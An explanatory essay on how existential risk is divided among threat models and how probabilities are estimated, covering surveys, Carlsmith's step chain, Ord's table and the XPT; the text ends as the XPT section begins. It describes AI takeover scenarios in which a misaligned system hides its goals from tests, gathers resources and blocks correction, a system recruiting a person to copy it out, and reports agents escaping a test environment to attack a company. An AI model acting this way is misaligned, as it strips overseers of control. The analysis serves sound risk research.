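# How existential risk is divided among threat models, and how much of it targeted solutions can remove

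## What does it mean to divide existential risk among threat models?

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a desirable future. The main proposed causes are engineered pandemics, nuclear war, natural events such as asteroid impacts, and artificial intelligence that people either lose control of or use against one another. Bostrom reported that people who had examined the question typically put the total risk for this century at 10–20%, but he added that these estimates rest heavily on subjective judgment.

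A total like that is of limited use for deciding what to do. A funder choosing between vaccine research and AI safety, or an AI company choosing between defenses against terrorists and defenses against its own systems, needs to know how much of the risk comes from each source. Researchers therefore try to divide the total among the possible causes. The result depends a good deal on what they count as an existential catastrophe and how they separate one cause from another.

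### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Extinction is the clearest case of existential catastrophe, but a definition limited to extinction would leave out futures that analysts fear about as much. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives several examples. A nuclear war or a pandemic could leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilization. A totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery. In both cases, humanity survives but loses most of its potential.

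In discussions of AI, the main example of this sort is permanent disempowerment. Humans might remain numerous, even prosperous, and still lose any real influence over where civilization goes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate this outcome from extinction and from irreversible collapse, though they allow that a single course of events can end in more than one of them. They emphasize that the loss must be permanent, so handing decisions to machines is not a catastrophe while people have a realistic way to take those decisions back. Some would dispute that even permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes this claim a separate premise of the argument, because a reader who expects AI systems to build a good future by themselves will see much less loss in disempowerment.

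Most disasters, even terrible ones, are not existential. A pandemic that killed a million people would be a global catastrophe, but it would kill roughly one person in eight thousand, and the survivors could recover. Definitions of "catastrophic" vary. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes it as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, while *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires at least 100 million deaths or something morally comparable. Even the higher threshold is far below extinction. Evidence that AI could help someone kill a million people is therefore only a first step towards showing that AI could end humanity, which also requires explaining why the survivors would not recover.

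That explanation can never be complete, because nobody can observe permanence. As Greaves points out, a person living just after a totalitarian takeover could not know for certain that the regime would last. Every estimate of existential risk therefore includes a guess about the centuries after the event. The choice of definition also changes how the risk divides, even between researchers who expect the same futures. One who counts only extinction will give a slow loss of human influence almost no share of the risk, while one who counts disempowerment may give it a large share.

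### What a threat model is

A threat model is a causal account of how a hazard leads to catastrophe, step by step. Here is a short one for AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes:

In one threat model, a company trains a very capable system whose goals differ from the ones the company intended. The company's tests miss the difference, so it gives the system wide access to computers, money and decisions. The system then gathers resources and blocks attempts to correct it, and humans permanently lose control.

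Each step in a pathway needs its own evidence. For example, an experiment in which tests miss a hidden goal supports the second step but leaves the last one as uncertain as before. Sienicki and Sienicki also conclude that a solution blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that pathway, but other pathways may lead to the same outcome.

This chain begins with misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, as when a terrorist group uses a chatbot to help design a pathogen. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, distinguishes the two by who the adversary is, which is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. The plan also covers mistakes, where a system causes harm that neither it nor its developer foresaw,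 and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organizations and systems with no single one at fault.

Threat models also differ in the kind of AI they assume. Early transformative AI is the first AI, at roughly human level, that can greatly speed up research and the economy. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in almost every field. A company might keep an early transformative system in check by having people review its work, but this could fail with a superintelligence whose work no reviewer can follow. Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, makes the kind of AI part of the definition by splitting a threat model into a development model, which describes how people arrive at powerful AI, and a risk model, which describes how that AI leads to catastrophe. If the development model is wrong, a solution based on it may not work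 on the systems people build.

Some threat models hold only under stated assumptions about the wider world. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, examines how many AI harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment, could combine into a catastrophe. He assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for humans to engage with it, and that no AI agents with limitless ambitions appear. Even if his argument is convincing, it covers only how dangerous such a world would be, so a reader who wants a probability for the threat must also judge how likely that world is.

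### The size of a threat and its share of the total

Two hypothetical researchers, Ines and Karl, both attribute half of all existential risk this century to AI takeover. Ines puts the total risk at 2% and Karl puts it at 40%.

"Half" here is a conditional share: the probability that takeover was the cause, supposing that an existential catastrophe has happened. The absolute probability of the threat is this share multiplied by the total:

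P(catastrophe from takeover) = P(takeover was the cause | catastrophe) × P(catastrophe)

For Ines that comes to 0.5 × 2% = 1%, and for Karl to 0.5 × 40% = 20%.

If told only that an existential catastrophe had occurred, they would each put the probability that takeover caused it at 50%. Each also thinks that eliminating the risk of takeover, with everything else unchanged, would halve existential risk. If they shared a fixed budget for reducing existential risk, they would agree that takeover deserved half of the concern, though they might disagree about which threat was cheapest to reduce.

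Ines and Karl may still disagree about how large that budget should be. Ines thinks ending the danger of takeover would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, while Karl thinks it would raise it by twenty. Karl might therefore support a long halt to the development of the most capable systems at great economic cost, and Ines could reasonably think the halt isn't worth that cost. They also disagree about the other threats, even though both attribute half of their total risk to takeover. Karl gives pandemics, nuclear war, misuse and the rest a combined 20%, and Ines gives them 1%. If someone eliminated the risk of takeover tomorrow, Karl would still put the remaining risk at about 20%, roughly ten times the 2% that Ines gives for all threats today.

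Researchers can also agree on the size of a risk but disagree about its share of the total. Suppose a third researcher, Mira, also puts the chance of catastrophe from takeover at 20%, but gives all other threats together only 2%. Takeover's share of her total is about 91%. She and Karl have the same reasons to fund work against takeover. If that work succeeded, Mira would think little existential risk remained, while Karl would think about half of it did.

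A threat's share can also change while its probability stays the same. If better vaccines and treaties cut Karl's other threats from 20% to 10%, takeover's share rises from a half to two thirds, although takeover has become no more likely. When a survey finds that a threat's share has grown, the only change may be that other threats have become less likely.

### Why the pieces do not form a neat pie

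Catastrophes rarely have a single cause, though the arithmetic so far assumes they do. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sorts the dangers into malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs, and then describes how they can combine. In one of its scenarios, an intense race and a weak safety culture lead a research team to mistake general advances in capability for safety work. This speeds up development and leaves less time to learn how to control the models, and a company then releases a powerful system that escapes control. That outcome belongs under AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs at once.

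Suppose that in a hundred futures that end in existential catastrophe, a misaligned system takes over in 50, a race led to a careless release in 40, and 30 fit both descriptions. The two threat models' shares, 50% and 40%, add up to 90%, but together they account for only 60 futures. An analyst who wants shares that sum to 100% needs a rule for assigning the 30 futures in the overlap. Assigning them to takeover, because it is the last step in the chain, cuts the race's share to 10%. Assigning them to the race, because it is the first step, cuts takeover's share to 20%. Both rules are defensible, but the first makes research on controlling AI systems look urgent, while the second does the same for agreements between competitors.

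Shah and colleagues warn that their four areas can overlap and do not cover every risk. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help copy it out of the company's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse. The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which asked researchers to spread probability over a short list of AI scenarios, acknowledges a similar weakness in its list.

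Many lists also mix causes with outcomes. Chin's six risks are weapons of mass destruction, cyber offense, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Loss of control is an outcome, a weapon is a means, and geopolitical tension is a background condition that could contribute to any of the others. This mixture makes it especially hard to compare AI with other dangers. If an extremist uses AI to design a pathogen, the deaths could be counted under AI or under engineered pandemics. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might reveal the positions of nuclear submarines and so tempt a state to strike first. One analyst will call the resulting war nuclear risk and another will call it AI risk, even if they agree on the facts.

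How finely to divide the risk is also a choice. Bales notes that one could split the harm from disinformation into harm spread on Mondays and harm spread on Tuesdays, but nobody does because it would be useless. More sensible splits can still change the ranking. Suppose takeover has a 50% share of the risk and misuse has 30%. If takeover is split evenly into fast and slow versions, each has 25% and misuse ranks first, even though nobody's estimate of the risk has changed. Chin, after reviewing many such schemes, calls the categories "fairly subjective". That seems right, and it is a reason to read any claim that one threat model is the most likely alongside the list it came from.

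Part of the risk presumably lies in scenarios that nobody has thought of yet, so no described threat model covers it. Bostrom thought that most existential risk over the next century might lie in rather speculative scenarios, to which no rigorous method can assign precise probabilities. Researchers also lack a full list of the scenarios that people have thought of. In *Solving the Right Problem*, the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute began a systematic review of existential AI threat models because the field had no consolidated overview.

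Leaving out a category for undescribed scenarios inflates the shares of known threats. If three known threats have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, setting aside a fifth of the risk for undescribed scenarios reduces them to 40%, 24% and 16%. The size of this category is close to guesswork, but it matters in practice because nobody can design a targeted measure against a scenario nobody has described. Only general preparations, such as institutions that respond well to surprises, have much chance of reducing this part of the risk.

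### What a successful solution can leave in place

The practical reason for dividing the risk is that a solution can do everything its designers hoped for and still leave most of the danger standing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum work through the case of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers or users intend. They consider artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which they mean AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work, and they list five ways it could bring catastrophe:

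- A misaligned AGI takes over.
- A person or group uses an obedient AGI to dominate the world.
- A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first.
- Rapid disruptions pile up until social systems collapse.
- People hand over power bit by bit to AI systems that each do as they are told.

They argue that perfect alignment alone removes only the first threat. A would-be dictator wants an obedient system, and a state that fears its rival's AGI may fear it more if the rival can control it.

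They grant that aligned AI could help with the other four, for example by giving good advice, so a solution may reduce risks it doesn't target, though it may also increase them. In a footnote, they suggest that the risks could be anti-correlated. Learning that takeover by misaligned AGI is unrealistic may raise the probability of catastrophic misuse, because systems that reliably obey are also more useful to people with bad aims. If so, subtracting takeover's share from the total would overstate how much alignment reduces existential risk.

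How much risk a solution removes also depends on the period it covers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that avoiding any of the five dangers once does not remove it. The first AGI might be harmless and a later, stronger system misaligned, or safeguards against misuse might hold for years and then fail when the technology or the people in charge change. The Google DeepMind plan covers misuse and misalignment in systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It excludes structural risks and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. Even if every measure in the plan worked, a researcher who places most of the risk in superintelligence, or in the slow transfer of power to machines, would think most of the risk remained.

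## How are the probabilities estimated?

Analysts can't calculate the probability of an existential catastrophe from past frequency, as insurers do for house fires, so they use other methods. Some ask researchers for a direct estimate. Others break a catastrophe into steps, or list the safeguards that would all have to fail, and multiply the probabilities. A few look for past events that resemble the danger. For AI, these methods give estimates from below 1% to above 60%.

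### Asking AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the results. The group randomly assigned each researcher one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly everyone also answered a question about long-run outcomes, in which they were told to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad".

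| Subject of the question | Respondents | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming machines that outdo humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

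The median for loss of control is twice the median for AI advances. This is odd, because a catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control AI is one kind of catastrophe from AI advances, so it cannot be more likely than the whole class. The two groups were randomly assigned and should hold much the same views, which leaves wording or chance as the explanation. Perhaps "inability to control" brings a more definite story to mind than "AI advances".

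But the medians exaggerate the difference. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share who say at least 10% rises slightly and passes half. The same thing seems to have happened in the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%. Across all three wordings combined, however, the share who gave at least 10% rose only from about 47% in 2023 to 51%, and the mean for the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

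Other comparisons also suggest that researchers do not derive these numbers from a settled model of the future. One question assumed that superhuman machines will exist, which should raise the risk, if anything, yet the mean answer was only 9%. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes probably lowered it. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their forecast for such machines 13 years earlier, while their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The forecast date also depends on the wording. In 2023, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, though the two milestones are nearly the same.

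Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the questions and reports critics' view that speculative scenarios distract from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, points out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up. This addresses the order of the questions but not their wording.

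Some critics suspect that people who write 5% mean something far smaller. Karger and colleagues, who ran a forecasting tournament on existential risk, gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's extinction probabilities were almost a million times lower. Grace replies that someone who has 0.0001% in mind and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and that the many answers of 10% and above cannot all stand for tiny probabilities. She also knows of no other experiment with this result. Her reply seems right about the median. Still, if examples and a different answer format can change answers that much, many people may have no settled probability for a survey to measure.

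### Who chooses to answer

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and about 10% did in the latest round. Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to respond, which would inflate the results. For example, if researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as the rest, the 47% of respondents who gave such estimates on the general question would correspond to about 31% of everyone invited. That would be a serious distortion, but 31% is still a large minority.

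Grace doubts that the effect is so big. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit when they reached the subject of extinction. She also found that the median among people who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was 5%, the same as for the whole group. This is good evidence that strongly worried respondents do not drive the median. It also makes the median less impressive as expert judgment, since these people had barely considered the question.

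Selection matters far more when an audience gathers because of the topic. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk where Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The 89 people who filled in questionnaires both before and after the talk put the risk at 50.5% on average beforehand, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023.

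Some of this gap comes from the questionnaire. Kestin and Soares used AI Impacts' general wording but told people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They also offered seven ranges to choose from, five of them above 20%, which may have made high answers look normal.

After about an hour of talk and discussion, the mean rose to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to draw a conclusion about experts, and some listeners may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. But the newcomers' answers suggest that a stated probability can depend a lot on which arguments a person has heard most recently.

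Estimates from well-known insiders warrant similar caution. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes a series of interviews with current and former employees of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade Research, which made the series, acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

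People who answer the same survey also disagree a lot, which selection cannot explain. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* to find the beliefs behind estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. He found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 on the claim that we can always turn a misbehaving AI off, and safety researchers averaged 1.29.

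The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. In Field's sample, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. He concludes that efforts to communicate the risk should start by explaining the concepts better. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read the literature. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, so it is too limited to show which explanation is right.

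### From many answers to one number

Even with a perfect sample, the estimate depends on how the answers are combined into a single figure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the general question in the 2023 survey ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A newspaper could truthfully report either that the typical researcher puts the risk at one in twenty or that researchers on average put it at about one in six.

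The combined estimate depends on how the answers are averaged. Suppose five researchers answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 19%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. They convert each answer to odds, multiply the five together, take the fifth root and convert back, which gives about 4.8%. If the most optimistic researcher changes her answer from 0.1% to one in a million, the median stays at 5% and the mean hardly moves, but the estimate from the geometric mean drops to about 1.2%. A single answer of 0% would reduce it to zero, and at least one in twenty of the actual researchers gave that answer.

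The mean suits a reader who thinks any of the five might be right and cannot tell which, because it fully counts the pessimist's 70%. The median limits the effect of a few careless or extreme answers, but it would be the same if the pessimist had said 21%. Choosing between them depends partly on who the reader thinks is credible, so no statistical rule can make the choice neutral.

Pooling also works badly when the answers have a common origin. Kauk put the general question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the human researchers gave. Kauk thinks this agreement likely comes from the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts. Pooling these answers with a human survey would therefore add almost no information. Human experts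 who read the same books and talk to the same colleagues have the same problem to a lesser degree.

### Multiplying the steps towards a catastrophe

Another method is to estimate the probability of each step in a threat model, rather than the whole probability at once. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* does this for one threat model, in which misaligned systems gain power over humanity by 2070. Each of his probabilities is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

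| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, highly capable AI that plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power against human wishes are much harder to build than ones that seek it but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
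| Some systems do seek power in this way and cause great damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Their power grows until they permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith added a note in May 2022 that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising the first five figures modestly, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, is enough to double the result, and many readers would struggle to justify choosing 40% over 46%.

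Critics argue that long chains of steps push estimates down. Few people like to say that they are 95% sure of anything, so they give each step a cautious 70% or 80%, and multiplying these figures leaves them confident that the outcome won't happen. If the correct figure for each of six steps were 95%, the product would be 74%, but an estimate of 80% for each gives 26%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A well-known example is the forecaster Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had named six stages that Trump had to survive and given him a 50% chance at each.

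People also forget to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. By Carlsmith's fifth step, readers should be imagining a world in which AI systems have seized some power and done great damage despite efforts to prevent it. Readers who picture today's world instead will probably give too low a probability. However, the damage might also provoke a strong response, which is a reason for a lower estimate.

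Defenders of the method reply that the multiplication is correct and that skipping it introduces a different bias. A vivid, detailed story can feel more likely than the bare event it describes, as may have happened with AI Impacts' question about loss of control. Defenders can also test a chain by shortening it. Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth figures together imply that, if people can build these systems and have strong reasons to, the chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070 is about 10% (0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4). A reader who would have estimated 30% directly has found an inconsistency and must decide which judgment to trust. Checking the chain this way seems a better response to the method's bias than abandoning the steps, because the steps still show where two people disagree.

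Carlsmith's 5% also covers only part of the existential risk from AI, because it leaves out misuse, gradual disempowerment and anything that happens after 2070.

### Multiplying the failures of safeguards

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from the opposite end and ask what could save humanity from extremely powerful AI. They describe four routes to survival:

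- Scientific obstacles stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Humans agree to ban the research that would make it so.
- AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
- AI has dangerous goals, but humans can reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems.

Humanity is doomed only if all four routes fail:

P(doom) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails | 1 fails) × P(3 fails | 1 and 2 fails) × P(4 fails | 1, 2 and 3 fail)

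Someone who gives each of the four routes a 50% chance of failing gets 0.5⁴, or about 6%, for the chance that all four fail. At 70% each, the result is 24%, and at 90% it is 66%. Two people who both describe each route as "quite likely to fail" could therefore differ by more than 40 percentage points.

The calculation resembles Carlsmith's. If scientific obstacles stop AI, his first step does not happen, and if safe systems turn out to be easy to build, his third does not. But Carlsmith's readers look for reasons to believe that each step towards disaster will happen, while readers of the survival stories look for reasons to believe that each safeguard will hold. Someone who finds neither kind of reason convincing may well produce a low estimate with Carlsmith's method and a high one with the survival stories. The methods also treat delays differently, because Carlsmith's first step has a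 deadline of 2070. A technical obstacle that lasts until 2071 prevents that step, but in the survival stories it only postpones the danger.

Multiplying the four 50% chances of failure together assumes that the routes are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chances of the others, which is doubtful. Suppose the world is equally likely to be "hard", with each route 90% likely to fail, or "easy", with each route 10% likely to fail. Each route still has a 50% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all four fail is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.1⁴, or about 33%, which is more than five times the figure under independence. Fast progress and fierce competition between companies could make the world hard by undermining bans, alignment research and oversight at the same time.

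Dependence can also lower the risk, if the failure of one safeguard strengthens another. SMARTmania recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face, which intensified the debate about AI risk. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Slowing development falls far short of banning it, but if accidents make restrictions more likely, a visible failure of oversight could improve the odds of the second route. Which kind of dependence is stronger is a matter of judgment, though shared causes would operate all the time, while an accident helps only if it happens early enough and leaves people able to respond.

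The list of routes may also be incomplete, and a fifth route with a 50% chance of success would halve every figure above. On the other hand, the four routes concern only whether humanity is destroyed. People who survive as permanent dependents of AI systems would count as saved, though many analysts would call their situation an existential catastrophe.

### Putting ranges on the steps

The hard and easy worlds are a simple case of a more general technique. An analyst who is unsure of a step's probability can give it a range of values instead of a single figure. A computer then draws one value for each step, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times.

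Suppose again that there are four steps, and that the true probability of each is either 10% or 90%, with both equally plausible. If the draws are independent, the mean chance of catastrophe is 6.25%, the same as if every step had a probability of 50%, because the average of the product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages. The median, however, is only 0.8%. In one run out of sixteen, all four steps come out at 90%, giving a 66% chance of catastrophe, and those runs contribute about two thirds of the mean.

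For two steps with uncertain probabilities X and Y, the general rule is:

mean of XY = (mean of X × mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is positive when high values of X tend to go with high values of Y. Linking all four draws completely, so that they are either all 10% or all 90%, gives the same 33% as the hard and easy worlds.

If each run is an equally plausible description of the world, the probability of catastrophe is the mean, 6.25%, and an analyst with these beliefs would be wrong to quote the median, 0.8%, as "the risk". The median is still useful because, compared with the mean, it shows that the danger is small in most of the worlds the analyst considers possible and very large in a few. Research that reveals which kind of world we live in could therefore be very valuable.

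The main criticism of such simulations, and a fair one, is that the ranges are guesses too, and that thousands of runs can make them look like measurements. Advocates reply that a single figure is also a guess, with the uncertainty hidden. A simulation at least lets them see which guesses most affect the answer.

### Comparing AI with past cases

An analyst can use history to estimate a probability by choosing a reference class, a group of past cases that resemble the one in question, and counting how often the outcome occurred. Laplace's rule of succession turns that count into a probability, even when the outcome has never happened. If the outcome occurred s times in n cases, the estimated probability for the next case is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

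If a list of 200 major inventions includes none that ended humanity, the rule gives 1/202, or about 0.5%, for the next one. But somebody else might compare advanced AI to the arrival of a more capable species among less capable relatives. If the relatives died out in six of ten such cases, the rule gives 7/12, or 58%. Both lists are made up, but with real ones the choice of class would also determine the answer, and people tend to choose the class that fits what they already believe about AI.

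The usual reply is to use several classes, weight them, and adjust the result for the particular case. This guards against overconfidence in one analogy, though the weights are also a matter of judgment. Estimates of when AI will match humans, which feed into steps like Carlsmith's first, can vary widely with the choice of model. Grace and colleagues compare several such models. One that compares AI's computing power with the brain's gives a median of 2052. Another, based on limited background information about how often research efforts succeed, gives a date after 2100, and a model of the insights researchers still need gives one after the year 3000.

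### No past catastrophes to check against

We can test a weather forecaster's probabilities by checking whether it rains on about 70% of the days when she says "70%". None of the methods above can be tested this way, because humanity has no record of existential catastrophes, and an extinction would leave nobody to record it. Our survival so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because anyone alive to check would find no past human extinction, whether the risk had been low or high.

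Waiting would not do much to settle which estimate is better either. Ines and Karl, the hypothetical researchers from earlier, put the total risk this century at 2% and 40% respectively. Suppose an observer finds them equally credible today and the century passes safely. Ines had given this outcome a 98% chance and Karl had given it 60%, so the observer's confidence in Ines should rise from 50% to only about 62%, leaving about 38% for Karl.

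Analysts can check some parts of these estimates. Tournament organizers score short-range forecasts of AI progress, and anyone can compare old predictions of AI capabilities with what AI can do now. But a forecaster who is good at predicting AI test scores two years ahead may have no special skill at judging whether humanity could recover control from a superintelligence.

Grace accepts that there is little reason to think the survey forecasts are highly reliable, and says people should treat them as rough estimates. She also argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government deciding whether to speed up a technology or regulate it carefully is already relying on some view of the dangers. Without an explicit estimate, the decision rests on the private guess of whoever makes it.

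## How does the risk from AI compare with other existential risks?

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known comparison in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. For each threat, he gave his own estimate of the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He counted any permanent loss of humanity's potential as such a catastrophe, not only extinction.

| Threat | Ord's estimate |
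|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, eruptions and other natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 |
| All threats together | 1 in 6 |

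Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is the highest, at three times his estimate for engineered pandemics and a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war. AI's conditional share is 60% (1/10 divided by 1/6). The rows add up to about 19%, slightly more than the 17% total, partly because Ord rounded them and partly because the chances of separate disasters add up to more than the chance that at least one happens. Dividing by 19% instead lowers AI's share to 53%.

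Neither figure is precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers show only the right order of magnitude. If his figure for AI is off by up to a factor of two and the other risks stay the same, AI's share could be anywhere from 43% to 75%.

Ord has not replaced these numbers. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he said that none of the risks had changed much relative to how coarsely the estimates were rounded. He thought climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the risks from pandemics and AI had changed in many ways without a clear overall direction.

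Estimates of climate risk have fallen for two reasons. Emissions are now heading well below the worst path that climate scientists had modeled, partly because of human effort. The UN's climate panel also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes the most extreme outcomes less plausible. The narrower range showed that the danger had always been smaller than estimated, rather than reducing it.

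On nuclear war, Ord pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals that was due to expire in February 2026, and the withdrawal of a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. He had kept his 2020 estimate low partly because he knew of no scientifically established way for an all-out war with current arsenals to cause human extinction, but larger arsenals could change that.

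Ord thought that a race between the largest technology companies had raised the risk from AI and that growing government interest had lowered it. He also took some comfort from the shift to language models, which learn much about human values from text and are not inherently agents. Companies have since built agents out of language models, which weakens the second of these reasons. In a later interview, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, Ord still put the total existential risk for this century at roughly one in six.

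### Why natural risk has a ceiling

Ord's figures for natural hazards have a firmer basis than the rest of his table. Humans have survived such hazards for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the chance of extinction in each century were p, the chance of surviving them all would be:

P(survival) = (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰

If the natural risk of extinction were 1% per century, humanity's chance of lasting this long would have been about two in a billion, compared with about 14% if the risk were 0.1%. The chance drops to 5% at a risk of about 0.15%, so a natural risk much above 0.15% per century is hard to believe.

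The actual risk may be far below this upper bound. Counting the roughly two million years of the genus *Homo* instead lowers the bound to about 0.015%. Our survival alone is weak evidence of low risk, since only survivors can look back, but craters, volcanic deposits and the fossils of other mammals also show how often impacts, eruptions and extinctions happen.

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every century, which seems reasonable for asteroids but less so for disease. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams describes how forecasters used the history of epidemics to estimate the chance that, by 2100, a natural pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The historical rate implies about 20–24%, but the median answers were 3.63% among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 8.14% among biorisk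 experts. Most forecasters thought that vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance had lowered the risk, though air travel and aging populations raise it.

New technologies have too short a history for this method. By 2022, the world had had nuclear weapons for 77 years without a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity. The same calculation rules out only an annual risk above 3.8%, and at that rate such a war would be 98% likely within a century. AI that outperforms people at everything has no history. Estimates for these threats therefore rely on judgment and depend on who makes them.

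### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ord's table is one person's judgment. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other relevant subjects.

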